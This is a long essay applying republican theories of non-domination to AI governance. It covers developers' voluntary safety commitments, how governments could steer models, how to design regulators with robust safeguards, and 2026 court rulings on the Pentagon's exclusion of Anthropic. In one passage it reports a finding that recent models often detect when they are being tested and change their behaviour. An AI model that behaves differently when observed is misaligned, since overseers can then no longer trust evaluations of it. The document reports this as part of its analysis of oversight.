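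| International nuclear inspections | Strained | States without nuclear weapons have little control over enforcement. |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Developers can withdraw their cooperation at any time. |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Companies revise the commitments alone, and affected people cannot contest releases. |

Rost's main example of a unilateral revision is Anthropic's May 2025 change to its safety policy, which outside observers said weakened the policy. He says Anthropic consulted neither affected people nor government bodies.

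The ratings are Rost's judgments within his own framework and should not be read as measurements. He says this himself and asks independent analysts to repeat the rating. He lists three ratings that another analyst might reasonably reverse, and the "failing" for non-domination is not among them. However, the question nearly guarantees that rating, because outsiders cannot contest promises that a company writes, interprets and revises by itself. His sample also cannot show whether the commitments did badly because frontier models are hard to oversee or because the commitments are voluntary.

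Rost's question is also broader than Pettit's theory requires, since people do not need a right of appeal against every private decision. A bakery can change its recipes without consulting anyone, because nobody's basic liberties depend on them. A critic who claims that developers dominate people must show both that people cannot contest a decision and that it affects something as important as their speech, property or ability to work.

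Rost's finding that no institution could compel a frontier laboratory to withdraw a model is also out of date. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models. This gave an arm of the government a way to stop a developer, but it gave no power to people whom a release might harm or to customers who lost the models.

Rost first developed the six questions in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), for a hypothetical superintelligence with authority over people. He argues that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate people, as the kindly master does. He adds that people must recognise arbitrary interference before they can challenge it, which becomes harder as a system's abilities outgrow theirs. As some evidence of this difficulty, his paper on current arrangements reports that recent models can often detect that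 they are being tested and change their behaviour.

### How a state can fail by doing nothing

A government fails its citizens if it leaves alone a developer that has unchecked power over their basic liberties. Pettit distinguishes social justice, which requires a state to protect its citizens from each other, from legitimacy, which requires that it not dominate them itself. A government that held fair elections, obeyed its courts and never threatened a company would hold its own power legitimately, but its society would still be unjust if it left people subject to the unchecked power of private managers.

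Competition protects developers' customers to some extent, because they can leave, but it does less for bystanders. A defender of non-intervention might still argue that competition and reputation already keep developers in check, and Pettit allows that social norms and the fear of disgrace can sometimes protect people without help from the law. But Rost argues that when one laboratory weakens its safety standards, its rivals have an incentive to follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a company can slow only its own work, so one that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier without making anyone safer.

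Republicans think the state has a duty to intervene even when a company has behaved well. Suppose a company controls the only model that can run a country's hospital records, and it has always charged a fair price and never cut anyone off. Republicans would still want the law to protect the hospitals now, for example by requiring the company to give a year's notice before withdrawing the model.

The duty to protect people does not entitle officials to whatever powers they want. Customers could go to court themselves to enforce a rule requiring developers to notify them, but a minister with discretion to approve every model would be a new source of danger. Stronger powers have to be justified by threats that private lawsuits cannot deal with, such as a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

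### The state over the public through developers

Suppose an official asks a developer to make its assistant avoid questions about a protest, or describe a disputed tax favourably. The official and the company's managers then share power over what the assistant says, and everyone who relies on it is exposed to that power. A user who gets an evasive answer cannot tell whether it results from an accident of training, the developer's own policy or a government request, and she has no published order to challenge. The developer knows about the request, but may not object if it needs the same government's contracts or approval.

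Access to models can raise the same problem. When OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, a researcher outside that group had no obvious place to appeal. OpenAI could refer her to the government, and the government could reply that the launch was OpenAI's decision.

The available checks depend mostly on people inside the company. Managers can refuse a request, and employees can reveal it. The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of its models would have limited the company's freedom to refuse. Users can also compare answers from rival models, including models they run on their own computers, but this helps only if officials have not pressured every developer the same way. Courts can act once somebody brings them evidence.

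A state dominates the public through a developer when officials can direct what a model tells people, or who may use it, without effective rules or public control. A statute requiring every assistant to refuse to give instructions for making nerve gas would not be domination, because people could read it, challenge it in court and vote against the legislators who passed it.

The philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whom Hamilton discusses, argue that algorithms could reduce domination in government because they have no will of their own and leave officials less discretion. They add the condition that citizens must have equal influence over those who run the algorithms. Otherwise an algorithm may carry out its creators' wishes. A government that could secretly instruct a developer would fail this condition, and it could reach millions of people without recruiting more officials.

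### Whether a company can be wronged

The case against corporate complaints of domination is that a company is an artificial body, with no life of its own to live and no ability to look anyone in the eye. The law creates it and gives it privileges, such as shielding its investors from its debts, and can attach conditions in return. Frontier developers also have far more power than the slaves and dependent wives who inspired the theory, so it seems strange to count them among the powerless. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for computing capacity worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

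A company may also complain because the state has stopped it from dominating others. In *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination*, Beaumont interprets the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill as holding that justly coercing would-be dominators takes away their freedom to choose domination but does not make them dominated in turn. By this reasoning, a developer forbidden to cut off hospitals overnight has lost an option but is not dominated.

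Pettit counts the domination of a collective body only as domination of the people behind it, so the case for taking corporate complaints seriously begins with those people. He gives the example of an employee whose boss could fire her for speaking for or against the government. If an official can ruin the boss's company, the boss has a strong reason to use the power to fire her, and the official can then silence her without contacting her.

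Staff probably have the strongest claim, because their speech and careers are at stake. Users who depend on the model for work or communication also have a claim. Investors have a claim to hold property under settled rules, but ordinary commercial losses do not show that anyone has dominated them. A tax that applies to every large company may cost shareholders billions without leaving them at an official's mercy.

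A company's speech can matter to people who have no connection with it, because developers know things about their models that the public needs to know, including the models' dangers and what officials want to use them for. If officials can punish a company for disclosing this information, voters lose some of what they need to control the government. This argument for protecting a company's speech does not require the company to have dignity or feelings, and it also applies to companies whose opinions most people dislike.

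These reasons support letting companies contest government decisions in court, often on behalf of people who could not bring a case themselves. They give a company a claim to known rules, reasons for decisions and an impartial hearing, but not to a particular result. The claim is more convincing if the company is accountable to the people it says it represents. If a developer defends its users against an official but reserves the right to end their access without notice, it is asking the state to accept limits that it rejects for itself.

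### Users abroad

Anthropic's withdrawal of its two models worldwide in June affected people who cannot vote in American elections. On Pettit's account, popular control keeps a state's coercion from being domination, but these people have no share in that control. A clinic in Kenya that uses an American model depends on both the company and the US government, which has little electoral reason to consider the clinic's patients.

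An American official could reply that nobody abroad has a right to American technology. This is a good reply to someone who has never had access, since refusing to sell a product usually does not interfere with a person's existing choices. It is less convincing once the clinic has rebuilt its work around the model, because an official who can switch the model off could then harm the clinic in a way that was not possible when it was choosing a supplier.

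The republican answer relies mainly on the users' own state. Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, assumes that the world will remain divided into many states. He wants no state to dominate its own people, and no other state, international agency or multinational corporation to dominate a people as a whole. *The Domination of States* (2016) explains that, on Pettit's view, whoever dominates a state also dominates its citizens. If the US government could disable Kenya's hospitals whenever the two governments disagreed, Kenyan voters would have less control over their country's policy, whichever party they elected.

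Kenya could reduce this dependence by using several suppliers or by negotiating a treaty that guarantees notice and a hearing before a cut-off. It could also run models whose weights are public, since no foreign official can recall them. But publishing weights also lets criminals use the models without the risk of being cut off, which a treaty would not do.

Relying on users' own state to protect them works badly when that state is oppressive. A dissident who uses an American model to avoid his government's censors gains nothing from a treaty that gives that government more control over access. He would be better off if American law let foreign users directly challenge a decision to cut off their access. This right would not require giving foreigners a vote. Congress could still restrict exports for security reasons, but officials would have to explain those reasons to someone other than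 themselves.

### Whether regulation only moves the power

An opponent of regulation can accept that developers dominate people and still think the state would make things worse. Officials with the power to block the release of a dangerous model could also block a safe one because its owners had annoyed them. Since a few companies supply most of the public, officials would also gain influence over everyone who uses the models. The public would then be dominated by a single state that also has police and prisons, instead of by several companies that at least compete with each other.

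*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) makes a more general version of this argument, close to Kolodny's, that a people strong enough to resist its government could also dominate any individual. Pettit's reply to Kolodny partly answers it, since citizens can be able to vote out a government without being organised to persecute a particular company. But a majority can elect a president who promises to punish an unpopular company. Elections alone would not protect that company's staff and users, who would also need courts that the majority cannot easily overrule.

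A law can reduce a developer's arbitrary power without transferring it to officials. For example, a law that lets customers sue when a service is suddenly withdrawn limits managers and gives ministers almost no new power. The objection that regulation only moves arbitrary power from developers to the state applies much better to laws that let officials decide case by case. In Pettit's example, a local council can hire lifeguards to carry out set plans for a few dangers, such as a swimmer caught in a current. The lifeguards would dominate beachgoers if they also had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

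A statute could list the dangers that justify halting a model and require an AI safety office to have evidence of one of them before it acts. But new models may create dangers that the legislature did not foresee. An office limited to the list may be unable to act against a new kind of disaster, while an office that can add to the list by itself has much of the discretion that the list was meant to remove. The legislature could let the office halt a model for a few days over an unlisted danger, with the order lapsing unless a court extended it. Even a few days could ruin a launch, so developers and their users would still depend to some extent on the good faith of whoever ran the office.

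## Whether safeguards must hold under counterfactual conditions

A legal system can reduce its dependence on officials' good faith but cannot eliminate it. How far it should reduce that dependence turns on which counterfactual conditions (situations that do not hold but could) its safeguards must withstand. The current head of an AI safety office may be fair, and the president who appointed her may have no quarrel with any developer. A safeguard is robust if it would still work under a range of other conditions, such as the office head having a grudge.

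### Three demands on officials

People who ask for robust safeguards may want any of three things. Pettit's theory directly supports the demand that a developer stay free from baseless interference even if the official's wishes change. If the head of the office wanted to block a safe model, something other than her conscience would have to stop her. Without that protection, the developer depends on her goodwill, as a slave depends on the goodwill of a kindly master.

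Safeguards should also survive a change of office-holder. Suppose the president has told the head of the office to follow her scientists' advice and would dismiss her if she ignored it. She cannot then act on a grudge against a developer. But this protection depends on the president's will from the start, because a new president could withdraw the instruction. A statute that courts enforce does not have this weakness, because it binds the next president too.

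Neither protection determines what officials do about dangerous models. An official might have no way to stop a safe model and still be free to overlook a dangerous one that belongs to a friend. No company would suffer baseless interference, under her or her successors, but two companies with equally dangerous models would get different treatment. The remaining demand is that intervention depend only on the risk, so that the same facts lead to the same decision for every company. It concerns equal treatment as well as freedom, and it protects the public, whom the friend's model could harm. It is close to Pettit's tough-luck test of whether officials' hostility changed the outcome.

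### Two conditions on a decision rule

A decision rule, in the sense used here, describes what an office would do in every possible case. An office that makes up its mind as it goes along still has a rule in this sense, even if nobody could write it down. The decision *D* to delay or release a model might depend on three things: the published risk facts *r*, the company's standing with the government *c*, and the official's own wishes *w*. In symbols, *D* = *f*(*r*, *c*, *w*). The demand that intervention depend on the risk alone then becomes two conditions:

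1. For any given *r*, the decision stays the same whatever *c* and *w* are.
2. The decision does change with *r*. The office delays a model when the facts show a danger named in the published standard, and releases it when they do not.

An office with the power to delay AI models must both respond to risk and treat friends and critics alike. If it delayed every model for 90 days, or never delayed any, it would treat friends and critics alike but wouldn't be responding to risk. It could also respond to risk among the companies it likes while delaying every model from the companies it dislikes, which would fail the requirement of equal treatment.

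The facts that count as evidence of risk have to be public in advance, at least in outline. Otherwise, an official who dislikes a company can search its test results for something unusual and call that the danger.

Some facts about a company are relevant to risk. If thieves have twice stolen models from its servers, its next model is more dangerous than an identical one that a rival keeps secure. If it has hidden bad test results, officials have reason to check its figures more carefully. But an interview in which its chief executive criticises the president does not change what the model can do. Requiring officials to consider risk alone is also a little too strict, since an office might reasonably weigh a model's benefits to hospitals against its dangers. It can do so fairly if it explains its method beforehand and applies it to every company.

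Suppose the office delays the release of a model that can break into hospital networks, and the company that built it has criticised the government. At least three rules would lead to this decision. Under a fair rule, the office delays dangerous models and allows safe ones. Under a vindictive rule, it delays critics' models and allows everyone else's. Under a favouritism rule, it delays dangerous models unless the government favours the company.

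| Model and company | Fair rule | Vindictive rule | Favouritism rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model, critical company (the actual case) | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| Dangerous model, favoured company | Delay | Release | Release |
| Safe model, critical company | Release | Delay | Release |
| Safe model, favoured company | Release | Release | Release |

Neither the company nor the office can prove its side from this case alone, because the office would have made the same decision whether it was responding to the danger or acting out of spite. The three rules also give the same result for safe models from favoured companies. If the government's critics happened to make all the dangerous models, an observer could watch the office for years without finding out which rule it followed. An equally dangerous model from a favoured company would be much more informative, because that case would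 differ from the actual one only in whether the government favoured the company. Courts face the same difficulty when they ask whether an official would have made the same decision if the company had kept silent.

The favouritism rule is easy to miss because the office never delays a safe model under it, and it treats a critical company just as a fair office would. But a favoured company with a dangerous model knows that it will lose its exemption if it speaks out, so it has a strong reason to keep quiet. The exemption also exposes the public to a model that the office should have delayed.

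If a court discovered that the office was following a vindictive rule, it could briefly leave the delay in place while a different official made the decision again under a published standard. The court would not have to allow the dangerous model's release in the meantime. The company would get a fair decision, though the outcome might be the same.

### Weighing interference by its probability

Some liberals, including the political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, agree that unused power matters but think it matters only in proportion to the chance that someone will use it. Carter and Shnayderman (2018) explain in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”* that this view counts possible as well as actual interference.

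Liberals can judge freedom partly by which actions a person can combine. If officials would block a developer's model release after it criticised the government, the developer can do either but not both. It is then less free than a developer that can do both, even if it stays silent and officials never block a release. Liberals also weigh each possible interference by how likely it would be if the person tried to act. By this measure, a slave with a kind master is less free than other people in nearly every realistic case, because the master may change his mind, sell the slave or die.

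Kramer argues that the chance of someone acquiring arbitrary power can be greater or smaller but is never zero. He adds that the best way to prevent people from using oppressive powers is usually to stop them from accumulating such powers, so his practical advice is often the same as a republican's.

An example with invented numbers shows where the two views differ. In one country, there is a 5% chance that the head of the AI office is hostile to a certain developer and will order it to hold back a safe model. A court reviews each order before it takes effect and stops 90% of the baseless ones, so the developer's chance of a baseless delay is 5% × 10% = 0.5%. In a second country, a better appointment process reduces the chance of a hostile head to 0.5%, but nobody reviews the orders, so the chance of a baseless delay is also 0.5%. On the probability view, if everything else is equal, the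 developer is equally free in both countries.

Republican theorists prefer the country with the court. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, argue that protections should make non-interference as probable as possible in every scenario where a powerful agent is hostile, however unlikely. Once a hostile head is in charge, the developer has a 90% chance of escaping a baseless delay in the country with the court and no chance in the other. They do not expect total protection. They think people have enough when they pass the eyeball test, meaning they can look others in the eye without reason for fear or deference. They also want social structures that make this protected condition itself as likely as possible.

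Most of the reasons for preferring the court can also be put in terms of probability. The chance that an official is hostile depends partly on what the developer does. If criticising the government raised that chance to 20% in both countries, an outspoken developer would face a 2% risk of baseless delay in the country with a court and a 20% risk in the one without. Carter can count this as a difference in freedom, since he asks how likely interference would be if the developer spoke out.

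The estimates are also uncertain in different ways. The 0.5% figure is a guess about the character of someone who may not have been appointed yet. If the true chance of a hostile head were five percentage points higher in each country, the risk would rise to 1% with the court and 5.5% without it. The court's success rate is uncertain too, but outsiders can study its past decisions, while they have no good way to measure officials' hostility. The simple calculation also leaves out the court's deterrent effect, since a head who expects to lose in court may not issue a baseless order.

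Even if the two risks were equal, whatever the developer said and for as long as it existed, republicans would still object to the country without a court, because the developer there depends entirely on getting a fair official. Carter and Shnayderman report that liberals answer that such a case is highly unrealistic, and that if it were real, the person would have no cause for constant fear and nobody would have reason to call her unfree. At this point the dispute has little bearing on how to design a regulator.

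Republicans are right to want review even when the officials look trustworthy, but review does not outweigh every other consideration. If the chance of a hostile head were 50% in the country with the court, the developer's risk of a baseless delay would be 5%, ten times the risk in the other country. It would be odd to prefer that arrangement just because it included a judge. The court could also overturn justified orders. If it overturned one in ten, some dangerous models would reach the public, and the calculation does not include that harm.

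### Threats that almost nobody notices

In 2003 the political philosopher Gerald Gaus argued that worrying about mere possibilities leads to absurd conclusions. He imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine, unknown to him, who maintained a battery of nuclear missiles as a hobby during the 1990s but never used them. Gaus accepted that the general made him slightly less secure, but found it hard to believe that his own freedom increased when the general gave up the missiles.

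Suppose a forgotten wartime statute lets a regional electricity inspector cut the power to any building, including data centres used to train AI models. No inspector has used this power for decades, and no developer has heard of it. It sounds strange to say that the inspector dominates every developer in the region.

Some republicans, including Lovett and Christopher McCammon, have avoided this conclusion by limiting domination to social relationships in which people take account of each other when they decide what to do. In *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, Bryan (2021) rejects this limit because someone can dominate people by manipulating their options without their knowledge. Bryan therefore accepts that the general threatens the freedom of everyone his missiles could reach.

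Bryan does limit which threats count. The interference must come from someone's intentional act, so an earthquake does not reduce anyone's freedom. It must also be able to damage a person's status as a citizen, which rules out many minor nuisances. Finally, it must be possible within something like existing social arrangements.

The general's missiles fall within these limits, and Bryan denies that this is absurd. On this account, robustness is a "litmus test" for institutions, not a direct measure of anyone's freedom. Considering a remote threat is useful because it shows where protection is missing. The general could keep his missiles because states regulated weapons loosely and enforced their laws badly. Governments can correct both failures. In the inspector's case the remedy is easy, since the legislature can repeal the statute.

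This helps people who design institutions, but it does not fully answer Gaus, who was objecting to a claim about how free he was. It also gives designers a long list of repairs but no order in which to make them. The forgotten inspector fails the test, and so does a minister with unchecked power who is openly furious with a developer. A legislature with time for only one amendment should deal with the minister, because he is much more likely to do harm. Bryan's approach therefore needs probability to set priorities, even if probability does not decide what counts as a threat.

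The political theorist Paul Sagar extended Gaus's objection to cover markets. OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, could raise prices sharply and hurt people worldwide, but Sagar thought it implausible that this possibility alone makes everyone unfree. Bryan accepts that it does, and thinks Google and other multinational corporations hold such power too.

Bryan also acknowledges that the more protections a constitution entrenches, the fewer decisions it leaves to citizens. This is a problem on the republican view, which holds that a state is legitimate only if its citizens control it. A constitutional ban on delaying AI models would protect developers from every future president, but it would also prevent voters from doing anything about a model that turned out to be dangerous.

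### Coalitions

The legislature can take away the inspector's power because a statute gave it to him. Simpson argues that no institution can take away the power people have when they act together. He imagines a slave with three kind masters. No single master is strong enough to interfere with the slave, but any two together are. The slave still has good reason to flatter them, because he can do as he likes only as long as no two turn against him. Pettit does not accept one master's kindness as protection, so Simpson thinks Pettit cannot accept the kindness of three.

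Simpson gives a more realistic example from India, where upper-caste villagers have lynched Dalits, whom the caste system treats as untouchable, for using a shared well. Suppose everyone in one village comes to reject the caste system. A Dalit can now draw water there without thinking about danger, but only the villagers' convictions have changed, and they could change back. If freedom requires external control, he is still unfree. Simpson concludes that this requirement must be wrong, and that freedom always depends partly on other people's civic virtue.

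The same argument applies to a carefully designed AI regulator. Suppose an order to delay a model needs a minister's signature, evidence from a safety office and a judge's approval. No one of them acting alone can delay a safe model, but all three together could, so on Simpson's reasoning developers still depend on them not to conspire.

Lovett and Pettit reply that people who could form a group do not necessarily have the power to act as one. To interfere with someone together, they must all want to do it, know this about each other, and have a plan, or a way of making one, that all of them are aware of. Lovett and Pettit imagine a woman who runs through a park every evening. Any two people who live nearby could overpower her. But if two of them separately wanted to attack her, neither would know about the other, and in a healthy society it would be risky to ask around. They are only a potential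 team, so she has no reason to fear each pair of her neighbours.

A "capable team" already has the necessary knowledge and only has to want to act. In Lovett and Pettit's example, a Black man comes into a café for coffee in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers dominate him even if nobody says anything, because they all know that if one of them tells him to leave, the rest will help force him out.

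Under this distinction, the minister, the office and the judge are unlikely to be a capable team if different bodies appoint them and a minister who privately asked a judge to approve a baseless order would risk prosecution. But if all three owe their jobs to the same party leader and meet him every week, requiring three approvals protects developers little better than requiring one.

Lovett and Pettit's reply refutes the claim that every possible coalition dominates everyone. But virtue is still necessary, because proposing a conspiracy is dangerous only where enough people would refuse to join and would report it. Lovett and Pettit accept that citizens may be unable to resist a government that intimidates them, or may not care enough to try. Their view still differs from trusting in kind masters, because colleagues, judges and journalists can supply the virtue that protects a developer,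 even if the official who wants to abuse her power lacks it.

Like Pettit in his reply to Kolodny, they treat the danger from a group that has not yet organised as a matter of probability, which brings them closer to Carter. Under either theory, a developer that saw the minister and the judge becoming friends would worry because the two had become more likely to act together.

### Whether justified interference reduces freedom

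In *Freedom as independence*, Christian List and Laura Valentini (2016) define freedom as the robust absence of constraints on action. They agree with republicans that freedom must be robust, but they think that even constraints that are justified or serve people's interests take some of it away.

Their case begins with ordinary speech, according to the summary in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Understanding Freedom as Independence* (2016). People would say that someone imprisoned for a crime is not free, even if the sentence is just. The state must also justify the sentence, and a theory of freedom ought to identify the constraints that need justification. If a just sentence did not restrict the prisoner's freedom, it would be hard to see what the state had to justify.

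List and Valentini also challenge Pettit's account of democracy. Almost every law goes against an interest that somebody would state openly. For example, a man who wants to keep all his income still has to pay tax. If the tax does not dominate him, they argue, this must be because some interests morally deserve to count and others do not. The theory would then define freedom partly by what is justified, which Pettit wants to avoid. Pettit's later account relies on control instead of interests, but Carter and Shnayderman doubt that this helps, because requiring equal shares of control already includes a moral idea about how people should live together.

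The dispute affects how long a fair office may delay a model. Suppose an office holds back every dangerous model for 90 days, whoever made it, though 30 would be enough to test it and warn hospitals. This rule meets both conditions on a decision rule. On List and Valentini's view, the developer still loses freedom on each of the 90 days, and the office cannot justify the last 60. A republican can also object to those 60 days, but only as needless interference, because the office's power is not arbitrary. On either view, treating every company alike does not justify a delay longer than the danger requires.

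Carter and Shnayderman raise the serious objection that nobody could ever be free in List and Valentini's sense. They describe Mark, whose wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife while he naps. Carter can say that this hardly affects Mark's freedom because she is so unlikely to do it. Republicans can say that she does not have arbitrary power because the law would punish her. List and Valentini cannot use either answer, since they reject the appeal to probability and count even non-arbitrary constraints. They therefore seem forced to conclude that Mark is as unfree as a slave.

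A similar problem arises with one of List and Valentini's own examples, the powers that the US Patriot Act gave the executive. Joe is a white Christian who works for an insurance company in rural South Dakota, and Musa is a devout Muslim from Pakistan who studies nuclear physics in the United States. Carter and Shnayderman object that if only the possibility of interference counts, the Act reduces both men's freedom equally, although officials are far more likely to use it against Musa. By the same reasoning, a law that let officials block any model would take as much freedom from a developer whose owner is a friend of the president as from one that is suing the government. A republican could answer, correctly, that the friend also has something to lose because he has to stay on good terms with the president, but the developer suing the government needs help more urgently.

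Moen (2023) argues in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* that if a theory counts more kinds of interference as losses of freedom, it has to accept less robust protection against them. He thinks List and Valentini's ideal is impossible because it tries to avoid this trade-off. He thinks republican freedom may be possible, but finds its requirement of protection too vague to be sure. Specifying the conditions a safeguard must survive would make the requirement less vague.

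### Which conditions to vary

It is reasonable to ask how a power over AI models would be used under a different office-holder, under a different governing party, or if the company had said something else. Office-holders leave, sometimes suddenly, and their powers pass to people the legislature never had in mind. Parties lose elections, so a party that gives its own officials broad discretion also gives it to its opponents. The question should cover the company's speech because a company ought to be able to change what it says, and a safeguard that works only for companies that keep quiet does not protect anyone's freedom to speak. These changes are all common, and each can give an official a motive to misuse her power, so they are much closer to everyday politics than the case of Gaus's general.

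A reviewer could take an actual order, change one fact at a time, and ask whether the office would still have delayed the model. For example, the other party might have been in power, or the developer's chief executive might have praised the president the week before. To answer, she would need the published standard, the test results and the office's decisions about similar models. If the office has no standard and keeps no records, neither she nor the developer can find out whether it would have treated another company differently. That is a good reason to require a published standard and records before a dispute begins.

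Any one safeguard might fail. A judge may be a friend of the minister, or a legislative committee may neglect its work for years. Developers and users should then have another body to turn to, which is one advantage of dividing the power to delay a model among officials who do not depend on each other.

The conditions on a decision rule are meant to keep officials' private wishes from affecting the decision, but the decision should still change when the public changes the standard through the proper procedure. If voters learn about a new danger and their legislature passes a stricter limit for every developer, a company cannot complain that the old limit should have survived.

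It is unreasonable to demand that safeguards survive the collapse of all institutions at once. If soldiers closed the courts and the legislature, no AI statute would protect a developer or anyone else. A safeguard that survived even this would have to put models permanently beyond the reach of any government, which would prevent a legitimate government from acting against a dangerous model. Bryan likewise does not require robustness to cover rapid and unforeseen revolutions. It is more reasonable to demand protection against a party that gradually fills the courts with its supporters, because people can see it happening and a constitution can slow it down by giving judges long, staggered terms.

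## How courts tested the Pentagon's motive for excluding Anthropic

In 2026 two American courts had to decide whether the Pentagon would still have excluded Anthropic from defence work if the company had not criticised officials. In August a judge in California decided that officials had punished Anthropic for the criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington decided that officials had acted because of a contract dispute, so part of the exclusion remains in force.

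### From contract talks to exclusion

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out facts that the two sides mostly accept. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. With these limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

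That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that surveillance law had not been written with AI's capabilities in mind. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, exchanged emails and draft contract terms with him from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026.

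Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay that called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with the company, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

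On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred any company that does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal determinations under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

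| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court that heard the challenge | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
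| Result in 2026 | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

Anthropic sued in California and in the D.C. Circuit on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the President's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

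### The retaliation test

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids officials to punish people for protected speech. Officials rarely admit to doing this, so courts infer their motive in steps. Lin required Anthropic to show three things:

1. It had engaged in protected speech.
2. The government's actions would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak.
3. The speech was a substantial motivating factor in those actions.

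The government then had to show that it would have excluded Anthropic even without any wish to retaliate, not just that it could have. Suppose an inspector closes a restaurant whose owner has criticised the mayor, citing a broken tap. The rules may allow closure for a broken tap, but if the inspector has let ten other restaurants with broken taps stay open, he probably would have let this one stay open too if its owner had not criticised the mayor.

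The government argued that the case involved only contract terms, not protected speech. Lin replied that contract talks can raise questions of great public importance, and that Anthropic had been arguing about the limits of the state's use of AI. A company that had only negotiated over price in private would have had a much weaker claim.

The government did not dispute that its actions would discourage speech. More than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures stood. In a supporting brief, 38 people who work in AI wrote that the measures discouraged professionals from debating the technology's dangers.

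To establish the motive, Lin relied on the timing of the punishment and on officials' written statements. Officials announced the punishment the day after Amodei's public refusal. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY".

The complaint in these posts also appeared in similar form in the official paperwork, where it is harder to dismiss as bluster. In a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the section 3252 designation, Michael explained how Anthropic had gone from a manageable business problem to an unacceptable threat. One reason he gave was that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". This is the most damaging evidence against the government, because it makes criticism one of the stated reasons for the penalty.

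The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without saying anything publicly. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and officials had acted only when it refused. Lin gave three reasons for rejecting this:

- The government had said in another filing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. Accepting the term would therefore not have removed the supposed danger.
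- Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised its work. The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.
- On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". An official who seriously feared sabotage would hardly be finishing a deal with the saboteur.

The first reason is the least convincing. The government could argue that Anthropic's refusal showed how strongly it felt about its limits, and so how far it might go to enforce them. But Lin found no evidence that the company had ever tried to interfere with a military operation or planned to.

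She also cited Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a danger. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a country that depends on a supplier it distrusts may want either to control it or to get rid of it. But if Hegseth believed that Anthropic might poison its models, forcing the company to supply them would have increased the danger.

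When the government acts as an employer or a customer, courts give it more freedom and weigh its interest in running its operations well against the speaker's rights. Lin held that this approach did not apply, because barring a company from the whole government and telling private firms to avoid it goes far beyond managing a contract. She added that the government would have lost even under this approach, because it had no evidence that such broad measures were necessary. Trump's order covered even agencies with no role in national security.

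In 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin's, ruled for the government in a similar dispute, *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*. A union of federal employees claimed that an executive order was retaliation, citing hostile remarks in talking points published with it. The order itself contained no such language and had a legitimate basis in national security. The Ninth Circuit concluded that the President would have issued it even without hostility towards the union. Lin distinguished Anthropic's case because the hostile language there was in the orders themselves, and because the government had not given a legitimate reason for such broad measures.

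The two cases together show a weakness in the test. An official with a grudge is more likely to win in court if he keeps it out of his orders and waits for a plausible reason to act. Anthropic's case was unusually easy to prove because of Michael's memo and the posts of 27 February, which a more careful government would not have written.

### Notice and reasons

Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's Fifth Amendment right to due process, which generally requires officials to give notice and a chance to respond before imposing a serious penalty. Damage to a person's reputation triggers this right only if the government also takes away something the person is legally entitled to. In a 1971 case, the Supreme Court applied this principle to a law that let officials publicly name people as excessive drinkers and bar others from selling them alcohol. Anthropic had similarly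 received a damaging public label and lost the right to compete for government work.

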